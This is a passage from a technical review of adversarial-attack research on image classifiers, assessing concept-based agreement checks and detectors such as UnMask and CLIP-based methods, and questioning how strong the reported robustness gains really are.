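The second step requires searching every picture within ε/2 for one that a neural network accepts. This is an intractable optimisation problem, so nobody could deploy the resulting classifier. But all of the extra computation happens at inference, and the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used.

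Conversely, one can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled picture within ε/2. To beat this detector, an attacker who moves x by up to ε would have to find a picture that gets the wrong label, as does every picture within ε/2 of it. The attacker cannot do this, because the midpoint between x and that picture is within ε/2 of both, and the classifier labels it correctly. This construction also requires an exhaustive search, and it reduces coverage, because the detector answers correctly only on unaltered pictures where the classifier was robust.

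Together, the two results imply that the option to refuse increases the distance by about a factor of two, if computation is unlimited. That doesn't directly contradict a factor of ten, because the two factors have different baselines. Tramèr compares the best possible detector with the best possible classifier. A published ratio is measured against the system's own label-only distance, which can be tiny if the underlying classifier is undefended.

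Suppose an undefended classifier can be fooled with a change of 0.1, and the check raises the required change tenfold, to 1.0. The implied classifier is then robust at 0.5, which is a modest claim. If the undefended classifier instead requires a change of 0.4, the same factor of ten gives a joint distance of 4 and an implied classifier robust at 2. Judging whether either claim is believable requires knowing how robust the best classifiers are.

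### The best classifiers for comparison

For CIFAR-10, the usual L2 limit is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, a typical change of about 2 of the 255 brightness steps. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results for all 20 classifiers listed for this limit on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. Their average robust accuracy is 76.36%. The best classifier labels 95.51% of unaltered pictures correctly and 87.28% under attack. It led the ranking as of July 2026, but the ranking's newest entry dates from 2024, so a better model may exist outside it.

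The leading model uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which adds a filter before each activation function in a network that has already had adversarial training, meaning training on attacked pictures. The filter flattens small variations around a feature's average value, so slight disturbances in that range have no effect on later layers. Improvements at this limit are now a point or two at a time. In 2025, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported 86.06% with a different architecture and large amounts of synthetic training data, against an earlier best of 84.97%.

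Accuracy falls quickly at larger distances. Tramèr measured one of the strongest classifiers of 2021, trained without external data, at several L2 limits:

| L2 limit for the classifier | Robust accuracy | Equivalent limit for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 66% | 1.7 |
| 1.35 | 36% | 2.7 |
| 1.45 | 30% | 2.9 |
| 2.0 | 10% | 4.0 |

These figures are five years old, and a classifier trained specifically for large perturbations might do better, so they are not an upper limit. They are still enough to distinguish the two examples above. A check that withstood every joint attack up to 1.0 on 87% of pictures would match what the best classifier at 0.5 already implies. If instead half of all test pictures needed a joint distance above 4, there would be a classifier with at least 50% robust accuracy at 2.0, where Tramèr found 10%. Either the check would contain an unreported breakthrough in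 classification, or the attack used to test it would have missed many smaller perturbations.

Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors. Many of the papers did not report robustness as he defined it, so he estimated the failure rate pessimistically by adding the detector's false alarms, its missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary errors. Even with these pessimistic estimates, the claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far better than any known. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy for its CIFAR-10 detector at an L2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%.

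Most of the 14 papers had tested only attacks that did not adapt to the detector, but testing with adaptive attacks was not always enough. Another detector faced adaptive attacks with an L2 limit of 4 on CIFAR-10, and its results still implied 56% at a distance of 2, compared with 10% for the best classifier. The same paper claimed to detect attacks of size 8.9 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. That is more than the average distance between a picture of a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could swap one for the other.

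Tramèr acknowledges a weak point in the argument. The implied classifier is allowed unlimited computation, and nobody knows whether that would make robust classification much easier. He gives two reasons to doubt that it would. For some synthetic problems, robustness provably requires more data, however much computation is available. And on CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on its training images, so the difficulty seems to be generalizing to new ones.

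Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, closely match the predicted factor of two. The best certified detector he cites reaches 37% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and the best certified classifier reaches 39% at 4/255. At twice those limits, the detector reaches 32% and the classifier 33%.

### Is it harder to attack several tasks at once?

Tramèr's theorem does not account for how the check works internally. Other research studies networks that produce several outputs from shared layers, as a classifier with a concept head does, but the results conflict on whether the extra outputs make an attack harder.

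Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argue that they do. They consider a network with M tasks and an attacker who tries to raise the average of the M losses. For a very small perturbation, the most the attacker can raise that average is the perturbation size times the length of the average gradient. Gradients that point in unrelated directions partly cancel when averaged, so with M independent tasks the length falls in proportion to 1/√M. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, their formula reduces to

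vulnerability ∝ √[ (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M ].

This is the reciprocal of the geometric factor above, with ρ in place of the cosine. For seventeen independent tasks, it is 1/4.1. If the tasks are perfectly correlated, there is no benefit. Mao and colleagues describe independence as the most favourable case for the defender, but that is true only if no correlations are negative, since conflicting tasks would cancel even more.

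Their experiments used street scenes from Cityscapes and indoor scenes from Taskonomy, with tasks such as estimating depth, finding edges and segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel). When they attacked all the tasks of a Cityscapes network together, segmentation did only slightly better than in a network trained for segmentation alone, with an overlap score under attack of 16.36 at best, compared with 15.75. The depth error fell more clearly, from 6.81 to 5.81.

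They also trained 110 Taskonomy networks on pairs of tasks and attacked only the main one. In 90 cases the main task was more robust than in a network trained on it alone, and the average improvement across all 110 was 10%. This second result concerns a different benefit, in which learning an extra task changes the shared layers and makes the original task harder to attack. A concept head added to a frozen network can't have that effect, because the path from picture to label doesn't change.

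Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the study with 935 combinations of Taskonomy tasks and found the benefit much less dependable. Extra tasks helped under L2 attacks, but they did not reliably help under L-infinity attacks when the limit was above 4/255 or the network was larger. With the two larger versions of one architecture, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attacker targeted one task.

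They present the norm as a main reason for the discrepancy, since the theorem covers only L2. The norm can't be the whole reason, because Mao and colleagues got favourable results with L-infinity attacks. Perturbation size probably matters too. Ghamizi and colleagues used a limit of 8/255 for both norms, which allows far smaller changes overall under L2 than under L-infinity. The theory therefore held in the setting where its assumption of small perturbations was most nearly true.

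They argue that the vulnerability of the individual tasks matters more than the number of tasks. They derive an upper limit on how much vulnerability a new task can add. When tasks are weighted equally, this limit depends on the new task and the weakest existing task, not on how many tasks there already are. The limit doesn't show that adding a task will increase vulnerability, but in their experiments adding one often did, mostly when segmentation joined the tasks under attack. For an agreement check, this suggests using a few concepts that are hard to flip rather than a long list of fragile ones.

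Their results tables offer the most useful comparison for joint attacks, measuring how much a task's error grows relative to its error on unaltered pictures. A network trained only to estimate depth scored 5.61 under ordinary PGD. When they added segmentation and attacked both tasks, depth scored only 1.99, so the pair looked much safer. They then wrote a stronger attack that keeps adjusting the weight of each task's gradient, so that tasks with a small share of the total loss are still attacked effectively. Under this attack, depth scored 12.86 in the pair and 13.57 alone, so most of the apparent protection was gone.

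The same thing happened more widely in those tables. The main task did better than it did alone in 16 of the 20 pairs under the ordinary joint attack, but in only 11 under the new one. Reweighting can't account for all of the new attack's strength, because the depth-only network's score also more than doubled, and a network with a single task has nothing to reweight.

An attack on a label and 45 concepts has the same problem on a larger scale. If it adds up the 46 losses, a few large ones can dominate the gradient while one hard-to-change concept keeps the picture from passing the check, which makes the measured joint distance too large.

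Ghamizi and colleagues also tried weighting tasks as a defense, reducing the influence of dominant tasks during training. This sharply reduced the measured vulnerability under PGD, but the reweighted networks were about as vulnerable as the originals under Auto-PGD and the researchers' own attack.

They still conclude that well-chosen extra tasks can help, and later work supports that. *GAT* (guided adversarial training, 2023) combines extra tasks with training on attacked pictures and reports 56.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, better than eight competing forms of adversarial training. GAT trains the whole network to resist attacks, so its gains don't carry over to a concept head trained on top of frozen layers.

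## Attacks that do not know about the check

The easiest way to test an agreement check is to run attacks designed without knowledge of it and count how many of the altered pictures it rejects. Nanda and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100. For each dataset, they took a random half of the test pictures that the classifier labelled correctly and altered them until the classifier mislabelled them.

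The attacks tested were PGD and three other standard ones. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. DeepFool treats the boundaries between labels as flat, moves the input to the nearest one, and repeats this until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the squared L2 size of the perturbation plus a penalty that applies while the label is still correct.

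| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM pictures rejected | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| DeepFool pictures rejected | 41% | 99% | 45% |
| Carlini-Wagner pictures rejected | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| PGD pictures rejected | 99% | 100% | 50% |
| Coverage | 91% | 70% | 84% |
| Unaltered, correctly labelled pictures rejected | 5% | 25% | 8% |

The last row, derived from the coverage and accuracy figures that Nanda and colleagues report, is the baseline for the detection rates above. The detection rates exceed this baseline in every case, and on CIFAR-10 they do so by a wide margin for three of the four attacks.

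On Fashion-MNIST, the check detects attacks almost perfectly, but at the strict threshold of 1.0 it also rejects a quarter of the pictures that the classifier labelled correctly. Of all the predictions it rejects at that threshold, 77% are correct. On CIFAR-10, only 48% of the rejected predictions are correct, so rejecting them does much less harm. The rejected CIFAR-10 pictures are also harder for people, who chose the correct class for 83% of them in a survey, compared with 91% of the accepted ones.

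Nanda and colleagues apparently attacked some pictures that the check would have rejected even without an attack. If the check still rejected all of them afterwards, leaving them out would lower the DeepFool rate for CIFAR-10 from 41% to about 38%, and the CIFAR-100 rates to between 40% and 46%. The other rates would hardly change.

### Why DeepFool gets through on CIFAR-10

The check detected 41% of the DeepFool pictures, so the other 59% passed with a wrong label. The attack did not use the concepts, yet for each of the pictures that passed, all 45 concept outputs matched the code of the wrong class.

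Nanda and colleagues do not explain this. Small perturbations can't be the whole explanation, because the Carlini-Wagner attack also minimizes the L2 change, and the check rejected nearly all of its images. One possibility is that DeepFool overshoots the boundary. It calculates each step from a linear approximation, so where the boundary curves, a step may land well inside the new class, where the concept head may also return the new class's code. The Carlini-Wagner attack usually stops just past the boundary, since going further only makes the perturbation larger. Comparing the classifier's confidence in the new label under the two attacks would be a simple test.

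A picture that passes the check by luck still counts as a successful attack, so the DeepFool results matter for the claim that the check makes attacks ten times harder. Nanda and colleagues do not report DeepFool's perturbation size separately. If its perturbations were about as small as their other label-only perturbations, a small change is enough to beat the check on more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures, and the large average they report for their joint attack overstates the change typically needed.

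### Why half the attacks pass with a hundred classes

On CIFAR-100, the check misses about half of the pictures from each attack, possibly because of the 0.98 threshold, which allows 99 mismatches. Each class code has 99 concepts, so even a picture with no detected concepts passes under any label.

The same arithmetic gives a more general rule. Let p be the number of detected concepts that belong to the predicted class, and q the number that don't. The mismatches are the 99 − p missing concepts plus the q unexpected ones, so

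(99 − p) + q ≤ 99 exactly when q ≤ p.

A prediction therefore passes if at least as many detected concepts lie inside the class code as outside it. If an attack changes the label and leaves the old class's evidence intact, p is 1 and q is 98, and the check rejects the picture. But an attack that makes the evidence weak or mixed can pass the check.

Evidence could easily be weak with this many classes. A well-calibrated concept head detects "shared by a and b" only if it gives those two classes a combined probability above 0.5. Suppose the head divides its probability equally among five similar classes, 0.2 each. Every pair then totals at most 0.4, so the head detects nothing and the check accepts any label. Or suppose an attack stops just past the boundary between two classes, and the head gives 0.4 to each and spreads the rest over the other 98. It then detects only the concept those two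 classes share, so p is 1 and q is 0 under either label, and the check accepts both. On CIFAR-10 the strict threshold would reject the same kind of evidence, because eight of the nine expected concepts would be missing.

The CIFAR-100 classifier is right on only 59% of unaltered test pictures, which makes this sort of uncertainty plausible. The uncertainty would also help explain why four quite different attacks have nearly the same detection rate, since detection would depend more on how clear the evidence is for a given picture than on how the attack works.

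Nobody has tested this explanation. Nanda and colleagues report how many concepts the head detects only for unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, about 91% of which have exactly the nine expected. The explanation also depends on the concept count being 4,950. With the 4,095 printed in their appendix, a picture with no detected concepts would match a class code at 0.976 and fail the check. Anyone with the model could settle the matter by raising the threshold slightly, to 0.981, which would allow 94 mismatches and so require p to exceed q by at least five. If the check then caught far more attacks, weak evidence was the problem.

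### UnMask and evidence from a second network

UnMask gets its evidence from a separate network, so a perturbation that pushes the classifier's internal numbers towards "bird" may not change the detected parts. To build the part detector, Freitas and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects, on the PASCAL-Part collection, which has 180,423 outlined parts in 9,323 pictures. They merged similar categories, such as 18 kinds of leg, to get 44 kinds of part. The detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding the right parts in the right places, was 0.56. That is normal for this type of network, but it means the detected parts will often differ from those in the class table even in unaltered pictures.

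The threshold on the Jaccard similarity has to allow for the detector's errors, and how much it can allow depends on how many parts the classes share. Suppose every class has ten parts, and the detector finds five of them in a correctly labelled picture and nothing else. The similarity is then 5/10, or 0.5. If the label is wrong and the two classes have no parts in common, the similarity is 0, so any threshold between 0 and 0.5 separates the two cases. But if the classes share six parts, a detector that finds every part of the original object gives a similarity of 6/14, or 0.43, with the wrong label, which is only slightly below the 0.5 for the correct one.

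Freitas and colleagues saw this effect in tests on four sets of three or five classes, with between 7% and 50% of the parts overlapping. Detection was better with five classes and 24% overlap than with three classes and 50% overlap. They suggest choosing classes with little overlap, and argue that mistaking a dog for a cat often matters less than mistaking a person for a car. That argument is reasonable for some uses, but an attacker who will accept any wrong label tends to get a similar class, and UnMask is worst at detecting those attacks.

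The attacks were PGD and MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, so that each step follows an accumulated total of earlier gradients as well as the newest one. Each detection test used equal numbers of unaltered pictures and successful attacks. One measure of detection is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random attacked picture gets a more suspicious score than a random unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the class set with the lowest overlap, the AUC for one of the two classifiers was between 0.95 and 0.97 for every attack, norm and limit tested.

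UnMask's best-known result is that it detects 96.75% of attacks while wrongly flagging 9.66% of unaltered pictures. This result comes from the combination with the highest AUC of the eight, which paired the same low-overlap class set with the L2 momentum attack at the smaller limit. That false-positive rate is a serious problem if attacks are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 pictures were attacks, UnMask would flag 97 of them along with about 956 ordinary pictures, so only one alarm in eleven would be real. The rate might also be higher in everyday use, because Freitas and colleagues tested pictures that contained a single class. A photograph of someone riding a bicycle also contains hands and ears, which don't belong to "bicycle" and lower the similarity.

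After flagging a picture, UnMask tries to recover the true label by choosing the class whose parts best match the detected ones. Momentum made little difference to detection but weakened this second step. With the ResNet50 classifier, UnMask gave the right label for 91% to 94% of unaltered pictures, depending on the class set. This fell to 61% to 72% under PGD with an L-infinity limit of 16/255, and to 55% to 68% under the momentum attack with the same limit. It stayed between 84% and 92% under the L2 attacks.

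Neither attack used the part detector's gradients, so the detector's errors were a side effect of perturbations meant for another network. Freitas and colleagues suspect that the momentum attack's perturbations transfer better between networks. The drop of 26 to 36 percentage points under that attack shows that the parts are less robust than assumed in the argument for UnMask, even though UnMask could still detect the attack.

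All of these tests are gray-box, so the attacker doesn't know that the part detector exists. This also affects the comparison with adversarial training, which UnMask beat by an average of 31% in accuracy. Adversarial training's very low scores under some attacks suggest that those attacks used the trained network's own gradients, in which case the attacker had full information about adversarial training but only partial information about UnMask.

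### How far the evidence follows the label

An attack that does not know about the check passes it only if it happens to move the concept evidence far enough to match the wrong label. Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019) measured this movement in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, using three datasets that list attributes, such as "blue head" or "striped wing", for every class. The datasets cover 50 kinds of animal, 230 mixed classes and 200 bird species. They attacked only the ordinary classifier, with repeated gradient-sign steps, and then predicted attributes from that network's internal features.

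Gulshad and colleagues found that the attacks moved the predicted attributes towards the wrong class. They compared this shift with the distance between the two classes' true attribute lists. On the two broader collections, the shift was smaller than that distance, so a small shift was enough to change the label. For the birds, whose classes are much more alike, the shifts and the distances between classes largely overlapped.

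In most of the misclassified pictures, the predicted attributes were closer to the wrong class's list than to the correct class's. The attribute model chooses the class with the nearest list, so this result follows partly from the method and is weaker evidence than it seems.

A partial shift in the concept evidence is consistent with the high detection rates on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Such a shift can change which attribute list is nearest but still fail the strict ten-class check, which requires all 16 concepts to flip. The CIFAR-100 rule is more like choosing the nearest list, because it accepts a mixture as long as the new class's concepts are at least as numerous as the others. The strictness of the comparison may therefore matter as much as the robustness of the concepts.

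When an attack changes the classifier's label, the predicted attributes don't always change to match. On the bird collection, under small untargeted attacks, the attribute model's label was correct about 30 percentage points more often than the ordinary classifier's. A detector could use mismatches between the label and the attributes, as AmI does for face recognition.

Gulshad and colleagues also ran a separate object detector on the attacked pictures to look for the predicted attributes. In the examples they show, it found attributes that the two classes share but not those that belong only to the wrong class. For a strawberry that an attack made the classifier label "mango", the detector did not find the mango attributes "has nutlets" and "is big". This supports UnMask's use of a second network, although a handful of examples is too few to show how often a detector would miss the wrong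 class's attributes.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Several newer detectors take their evidence from vision-language models, which score how well a picture fits a text. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes ConceptLens, the closest of these to an agreement check. ConceptLens treats the classifier's label as a concept and pairs the picture with a short text about that concept. It then measures how similar the picture and the text are, how strongly the model predicts the concept, and which parts of the picture the concept depends on. A picture of a bicycle labelled "bird" should fit a text about birds badly. The text replaces UnMask's table, so nobody has to outline wheels or list the parts of each class.

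Other detectors look for signs of an attack without comparing the evidence with the label. *Concept-SAE* (2025) reports that concept scores are more uncertain for misclassified and attacked pictures, and uses that uncertainty to detect FGSM attacks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) measures how closely an object detector agrees with a second model, which outlines objects, on what is in the picture and where. An attack on the object detector often leaves the second model unaffected, much as in UnMask.

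*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses ten texts about image quality, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". The detector needs 200 unaltered pictures to establish what normal scores look like, but no attacked pictures for training. The researchers tested it on four classifiers with seven attacks, all of which target only the classifier. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, the AUC was between 0.83 and 0.998 for FGSM, PGD and two related attacks, but between 0.63 and 0.86 for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The perturbations from these two follow the edges of objects, so they look less like noise.

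DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks are about equally hard for the CLIP detector to catch, whereas the concept check of Nanda and colleagues caught nearly every Carlini-Wagner image on CIFAR-10 but missed most DeepFool images. How detectable an attack is therefore depends heavily on the detector, and good results against a few standard attacks are a poor predictor of results against others.

Blind tests, in which the attacker does not know about the detector, are an even poorer guide to how it performs against an attacker who does. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested both situations in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. Their detector compares a picture with 70 texts on broad subjects such as animals, vehicles and food, summarises the scores in 43 numbers, and feeds these to a small network trained to recognise attacks. In the blind tests,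 the network was trained on examples of the same attack it later had to detect. In the aware tests, the attack also took the detector into account.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, blind | CIFAR-10, aware | STL-10, blind | STL-10, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.989 | 0.824 | 0.980 | 0.860 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.996 | 0.786 | 0.982 | 0.814 |
| Flow | 0.999 | 0.769 | 0.995 | 0.841 |

The numbers are AUCs. STL-10 is another ten-class image collection, and the Flow attack warps the picture slightly instead of adding noise. The share of pairs in which the unaltered picture gets the more suspicious score rises from about one in 240 for the blind Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 to more than one in five for the aware version. Flow is the easiest of the three attacks to detect on CIFAR-10 when it is blind and the hardest when it is aware, so the blind results don't predict which aware attack will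 be hardest to detect.

The blind and aware tests were set up somewhat differently, and this detector doesn't use the label, so an agreement check might lose more or less than this detector did. But an attacker who knows about a concept head can use its gradients to find which pixel changes would flip each concept, and the blind attacks didn't use that information.

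## The experiment that measured the cost of passing the check

The factor of ten comes from an attack that uses the gradients of the concept head, which the blind attacks did not use. Nanda and colleagues changed PGD's loss and ran the attack against their checks for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which accept a prediction only if all 45 concepts match the class code.

### How the joint attack works

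The label layer and the concept head take the same internal numbers as input, so an attacker can influence either output only by changing those numbers.

The attack tries to increase

L = L_label(x, y) − L_concept(x, c)

where x is the picture, y is its true label and c is the class code of the label that the network currently predicts. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss for the label. The second is binary cross-entropy, which is low when the head gives a high probability to every concept in the class code and a low one to all the others. Because of the minus sign, increasing L brings the concept evidence into line with the predicted label.

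Starting from the unaltered picture x(0), the attack repeats three operations:

1. Move the picture along the gradient, x(k+1) = x(k) + η · ∇L, where η is a fixed step size.
2. If the L2 distance between x(k+1) and x(0) exceeds the limit ρ, pull the picture straight back to distance ρ.
3. Run the network on the result. Stop if the label is wrong and the check accepts it.

Suppose x(0) is a picture of a cat that the network labels correctly. The class code is then the cat code, which the head already detects. At first, the label term pushes the picture away from "cat" while the concept term holds the cat concepts in place. When the label changes to "dog", the class code becomes the dog code. Sixteen concepts no longer match it, so the concept term starts pushing them towards it. If a later step changes the label to "deer", the class code changes again.

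The printed algorithm contains mistakes, so the code that produced the results probably differs from it in places. For example, the algorithm computes the concept loss from the label layer's output, which has ten numbers, but the loss needs 45. The algorithm also uses one symbol for both the detected concepts and the class code, though a comment beside the loss shows that the class code is the intended target.

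### Distances and surveys

Nanda and colleagues report these mean L2 distances. The figures after the ± signs are presumably standard deviations.

| | Label only | Label and concepts | Label and confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.31 ± 0.20 | 5.31 ± 5.62 | 0.35 ± 0.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.26 ± 0.14 | 3.16 ± 2.85 | 0.49 ± 0.22 |

The mean joint distance is 17 times the label-only distance on CIFAR-10 and 12 times on Fashion-MNIST. (The last column belongs to a rival method of rejecting predictions, discussed below.)

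They also tested whether people could see the perturbations. For each kind of attack, they randomly picked 50 altered pictures and ran two surveys, each with 25 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. In one survey, workers saw the altered pictures and their originals one at a time and judged whether each was altered. In the other, workers saw each altered picture beside its original and chose the altered one. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time in both surveys.

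| Correct judgements | One picture at a time | Altered picture beside original |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only perturbations | 49.8% | 58.8% |
| Joint perturbations | 85.0% | 95.7% |

Workers could not spot the label-only perturbations in single pictures. They did slightly better than chance when they could compare the picture with the original, so these perturbations are not completely invisible. The joint perturbations were usually obvious, and Nanda and colleagues conclude that the check is difficult to attack without people noticing.

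The survey made the alterations easier to notice than they would often be in practice. Workers saw the 32-by-32 pictures enlarged to 256 by 256, had unlimited time, and knew that some were altered. The 85% figure applies only to the perturbations this one attack found.

### Comparison with a confidence threshold

A simpler way to reject doubtful predictions is to accept only confident ones. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so Nanda and colleagues first applied temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant so that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. They then chose a confidence threshold that accepted the same share of unaltered pictures as the concept check.

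At equal coverage, the two methods accepted predictions of about the same accuracy. The concepts therefore gave no clear advantage in catching ordinary mistakes, and the case for using them depends on the attack distances, which differed greatly. On CIFAR-10, attacks that had to exceed the confidence threshold needed a mean distance of 0.35, only 13% more than attacks on the label alone. The joint distance was 15 times the confidence-threshold distance on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 times on Fashion-MNIST.

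A gap this wide is surprising, because the concepts contain no information beyond the class. The right probability for "shared by cat and dog" is the probability of "cat" plus that of "dog". If a concept head had learned this perfectly and an attack raised the probability of "dog" to 51%, all nine dog concepts would have probabilities above 0.5. The other 36 would have at most 0.49, because the remaining classes share only 49%, so the check would accept the picture. A perfect concept head would add very little to a requirement that the network be at least 50% confident.

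The real head might still differ from this ideal in a way that helps the defender. It learned from unaltered pictures, and on altered ones it may disagree with the label layer even when that layer is very confident. Or there may be an easier way to pass the check that the joint attack missed. To find out, one could continue a label-only attack after the label changes, until the wrong label reaches 99% probability, and record whether the check accepts the picture along the way. Nanda and colleagues don't report such a test.

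A high detection rate on blind attacks doesn't show that the check is hard to pass. Most of these attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label, so they stop where the two leading classes have similar probabilities. At such a point, even a nearly perfect head would give 16 of the concepts probabilities close to 0.5, and a small error in any one of them would make the strict check reject the picture. An attack that went slightly past that point might pass the check.

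### How well the joint attack searched

Every distance in the table of results is an upper bound on the distance needed, and the agreement check has no corresponding lower bound. Nanda, the lead author, also treated attack distances as upper bounds in his later doctoral dissertation, *Foundations of Trustworthy Deep Learning* (2024). A chapter on whether some groups of inputs are easier to attack than others pairs the upper bound from adversarial attacks with a lower bound from randomized smoothing, a technique that derives a guaranteed safe distance from the network's predictions on many noisy copies of a picture.

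Several features of the joint attack could make its upper bound loose. The concept target changes when the label does, and until then the concept term resists changes that the attack will later need. This resistance is probably weak at first, because the concept loss starts near its minimum, where its gradient is almost zero, but it grows as the concepts move. The attack also settles on the first wrong label it reaches. The nearest label boundary might lead to "deer" even when a smaller total change would pass the whole check as "dog".

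A targeted attack would avoid both problems. The attacker would run it nine times for each picture, once per wrong class, with that class's code as the target from the first step, and keep the smallest perturbation that passed. (An attacker could also aim at the shared internal numbers directly.)

The balance between the two loss terms is another weak point. Both have a weight of one, and Nanda and colleagues don't mention trying to tune the weights. The effect of this choice depends on whether the concept loss is a sum or an average over the 45 concepts, which they don't specify. Many software libraries average by default. Suppose the loss is averaged and a picture has a wrong label and 44 matching concepts, with the last concept just on the wrong side of 0.5. The gradient of the concept loss with respect to that concept's raw output is about 0.5/45, or 0.011. The gradient of the label loss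 with respect to the true label's raw output is at least 0.5. The gradient is therefore at least 45 times as large for a label the attack has already changed as for the one concept it still needs to flip. Ghamizi and colleagues encountered the same kind of imbalance when they attacked several tasks at once.

The printed loop also has no step that shrinks a successful perturbation. It returns the first picture that passes, even if it took an indirect route to get there. An attacker could easily shrink the perturbation by searching the straight line between the original picture and the successful one for a passing picture closer to the original. If the passing part of the line has no gaps, ten steps of binary search locate the end nearest the original to within about a thousandth of the line's length. This search can reduce a reported distance but never increase it.

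The label-only attack may have had this advantage. Nanda and colleagues ran their standard attacks with Foolbox, a public software library. According to the Foolbox documentation page *Gradient-based attacks*, PGD by default runs a 20-round binary search over the limit and step size to find smaller perturbations. Nanda and colleagues don't specify whether they kept this default. If they did, the label-only attack's 0.31 came from a search for the smallest change, while the 5.31 did not.

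However, the choice of attack might have made the measured ratio too small. Foolbox offers separate L2 and L-infinity versions of a method closely related to PGD, and its standard PGD seems to correspond to the L-infinity version. A label-only attack designed for the L2 norm might have needed less than 0.31.

The appendix gives no value for ρ, but the reported distances have a mean of 5.31 and a standard deviation of 5.62, so the largest must be at least 11.3. This means ρ was at least that large, or 36 times the mean label-only distance. With ρ this large, projection can have affected the final position of at most about half the pictures. For the rest, the reported distance is the distance at which the fixed-step search first passed the check.

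The appendix also doesn't give the number of steps or the share of pictures on which the attack succeeded. As printed, the loop would run forever on a picture that never passed the check. Either every picture passed, or the code stopped after some number of steps and the mean leaves out the failures or counts them incorrectly.

### The spread, and what DeepFool adds

The means are also an incomplete summary because the joint distances vary so much. Suppose both the joint and label-only distances follow log-normal distributions, which are common for positive quantities with a few very large values. The median joint distance would then be about 3.6 on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST, and the median label-only distance would be about 0.26 and 0.23. The ratios of the medians would be 14 and 10, compared with 17 and 12 for the means, so a long tail of this kind would not account for the factor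 of ten.

But the same mean and standard deviation would fit a very different set of CIFAR-10 pictures, in which 56% need a distance of only 0.35 and the rest need 11.7. The median joint distance would then be almost the same as the label-only median. Nanda and colleagues plotted the full distributions and described the joint perturbations as much larger, so their attack probably did not produce a split like this.

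A better attack might pass the check with smaller perturbations. DeepFool did not use the concepts, yet 59% of the CIFAR-10 pictures it altered passed the check. Foolbox describes its DeepFool attack as close to optimal, and by default the library measures perturbations by mean squared error, which ranks changes to a picture in the same order as the L2 norm. DeepFool's perturbations were therefore probably small.

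Suppose they averaged 0.31, like the label-only ones. An attacker could run both attacks on each picture and keep the smaller perturbation that passes. The joint distance would then be about 0.31 for 59% of the pictures, and the median would be close to that. If the joint attack still needed 5.31 on average for the other 41%, the overall mean would fall to 2.4, less than eight times the label-only mean. The check would barely protect the typical picture, even though the mean would still be well above the label-only mean.

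This calculation rests on the unreported size of DeepFool's perturbations, and anyone with the altered pictures could check it.

### How large the perturbations are

It is unclear whether Nanda and colleagues measured the distances before or after rescaling the pixel values, so the table below covers both cases. It converts the mean distances into a typical change per pixel value, in steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

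| | Label only | Label and concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, measured before rescaling | 1.4 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, measured after rescaling | 0.7 | 12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, measured before rescaling | 2.4 | 29 |
| Fashion-MNIST, measured after rescaling | 0.7 | 9 |

How remarkable the joint distances are in absolute terms depends on the scale. If the median of 3.6 is on the 0-to-1 scale, Tramèr's argument would imply a classifier much more robust than the best he measured, but half that distance would not. A network with no training against attacks is unlikely to be that robust, so if Nanda and colleagues measured the distances before rescaling, a weak attack is the more likely explanation.

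Nanda and colleagues report no joint distances for CIFAR-100. They present automatic concept construction as a way to scale agreement checks to very large numbers of classes, but they tested the claim about attack distance only with ten classes. The CIFAR-100 check also uses the lenient threshold, which lets an attacker pass by switching concepts off. The ten-class ratios are therefore a poor guide to how the CIFAR-100 check would perform.

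### Ordinary mistakes that already pass

An attacker is not the only source of a wrong label with matching evidence. To choose pictures for another survey, Nanda and colleagues divided the unaltered CIFAR-10 test set by whether the label was right and whether the check accepted it. Their figures give the following counts for the 10,000 test pictures:

| | Label correct | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
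| Accepted by the check | 8,460 | 660 |
| Rejected by the check | about 370 | about 510 |

The check accepts 660 of the network's roughly 1,170 ordinary errors, or 56%. The split between correct and wrong labels in the bottom row is approximate because it rests partly on a sample of 50 pictures. Elsewhere in the paper, Nanda and colleagues report that 48% of rejected predictions are correct, which would raise the share of errors the check accepts to 59%.

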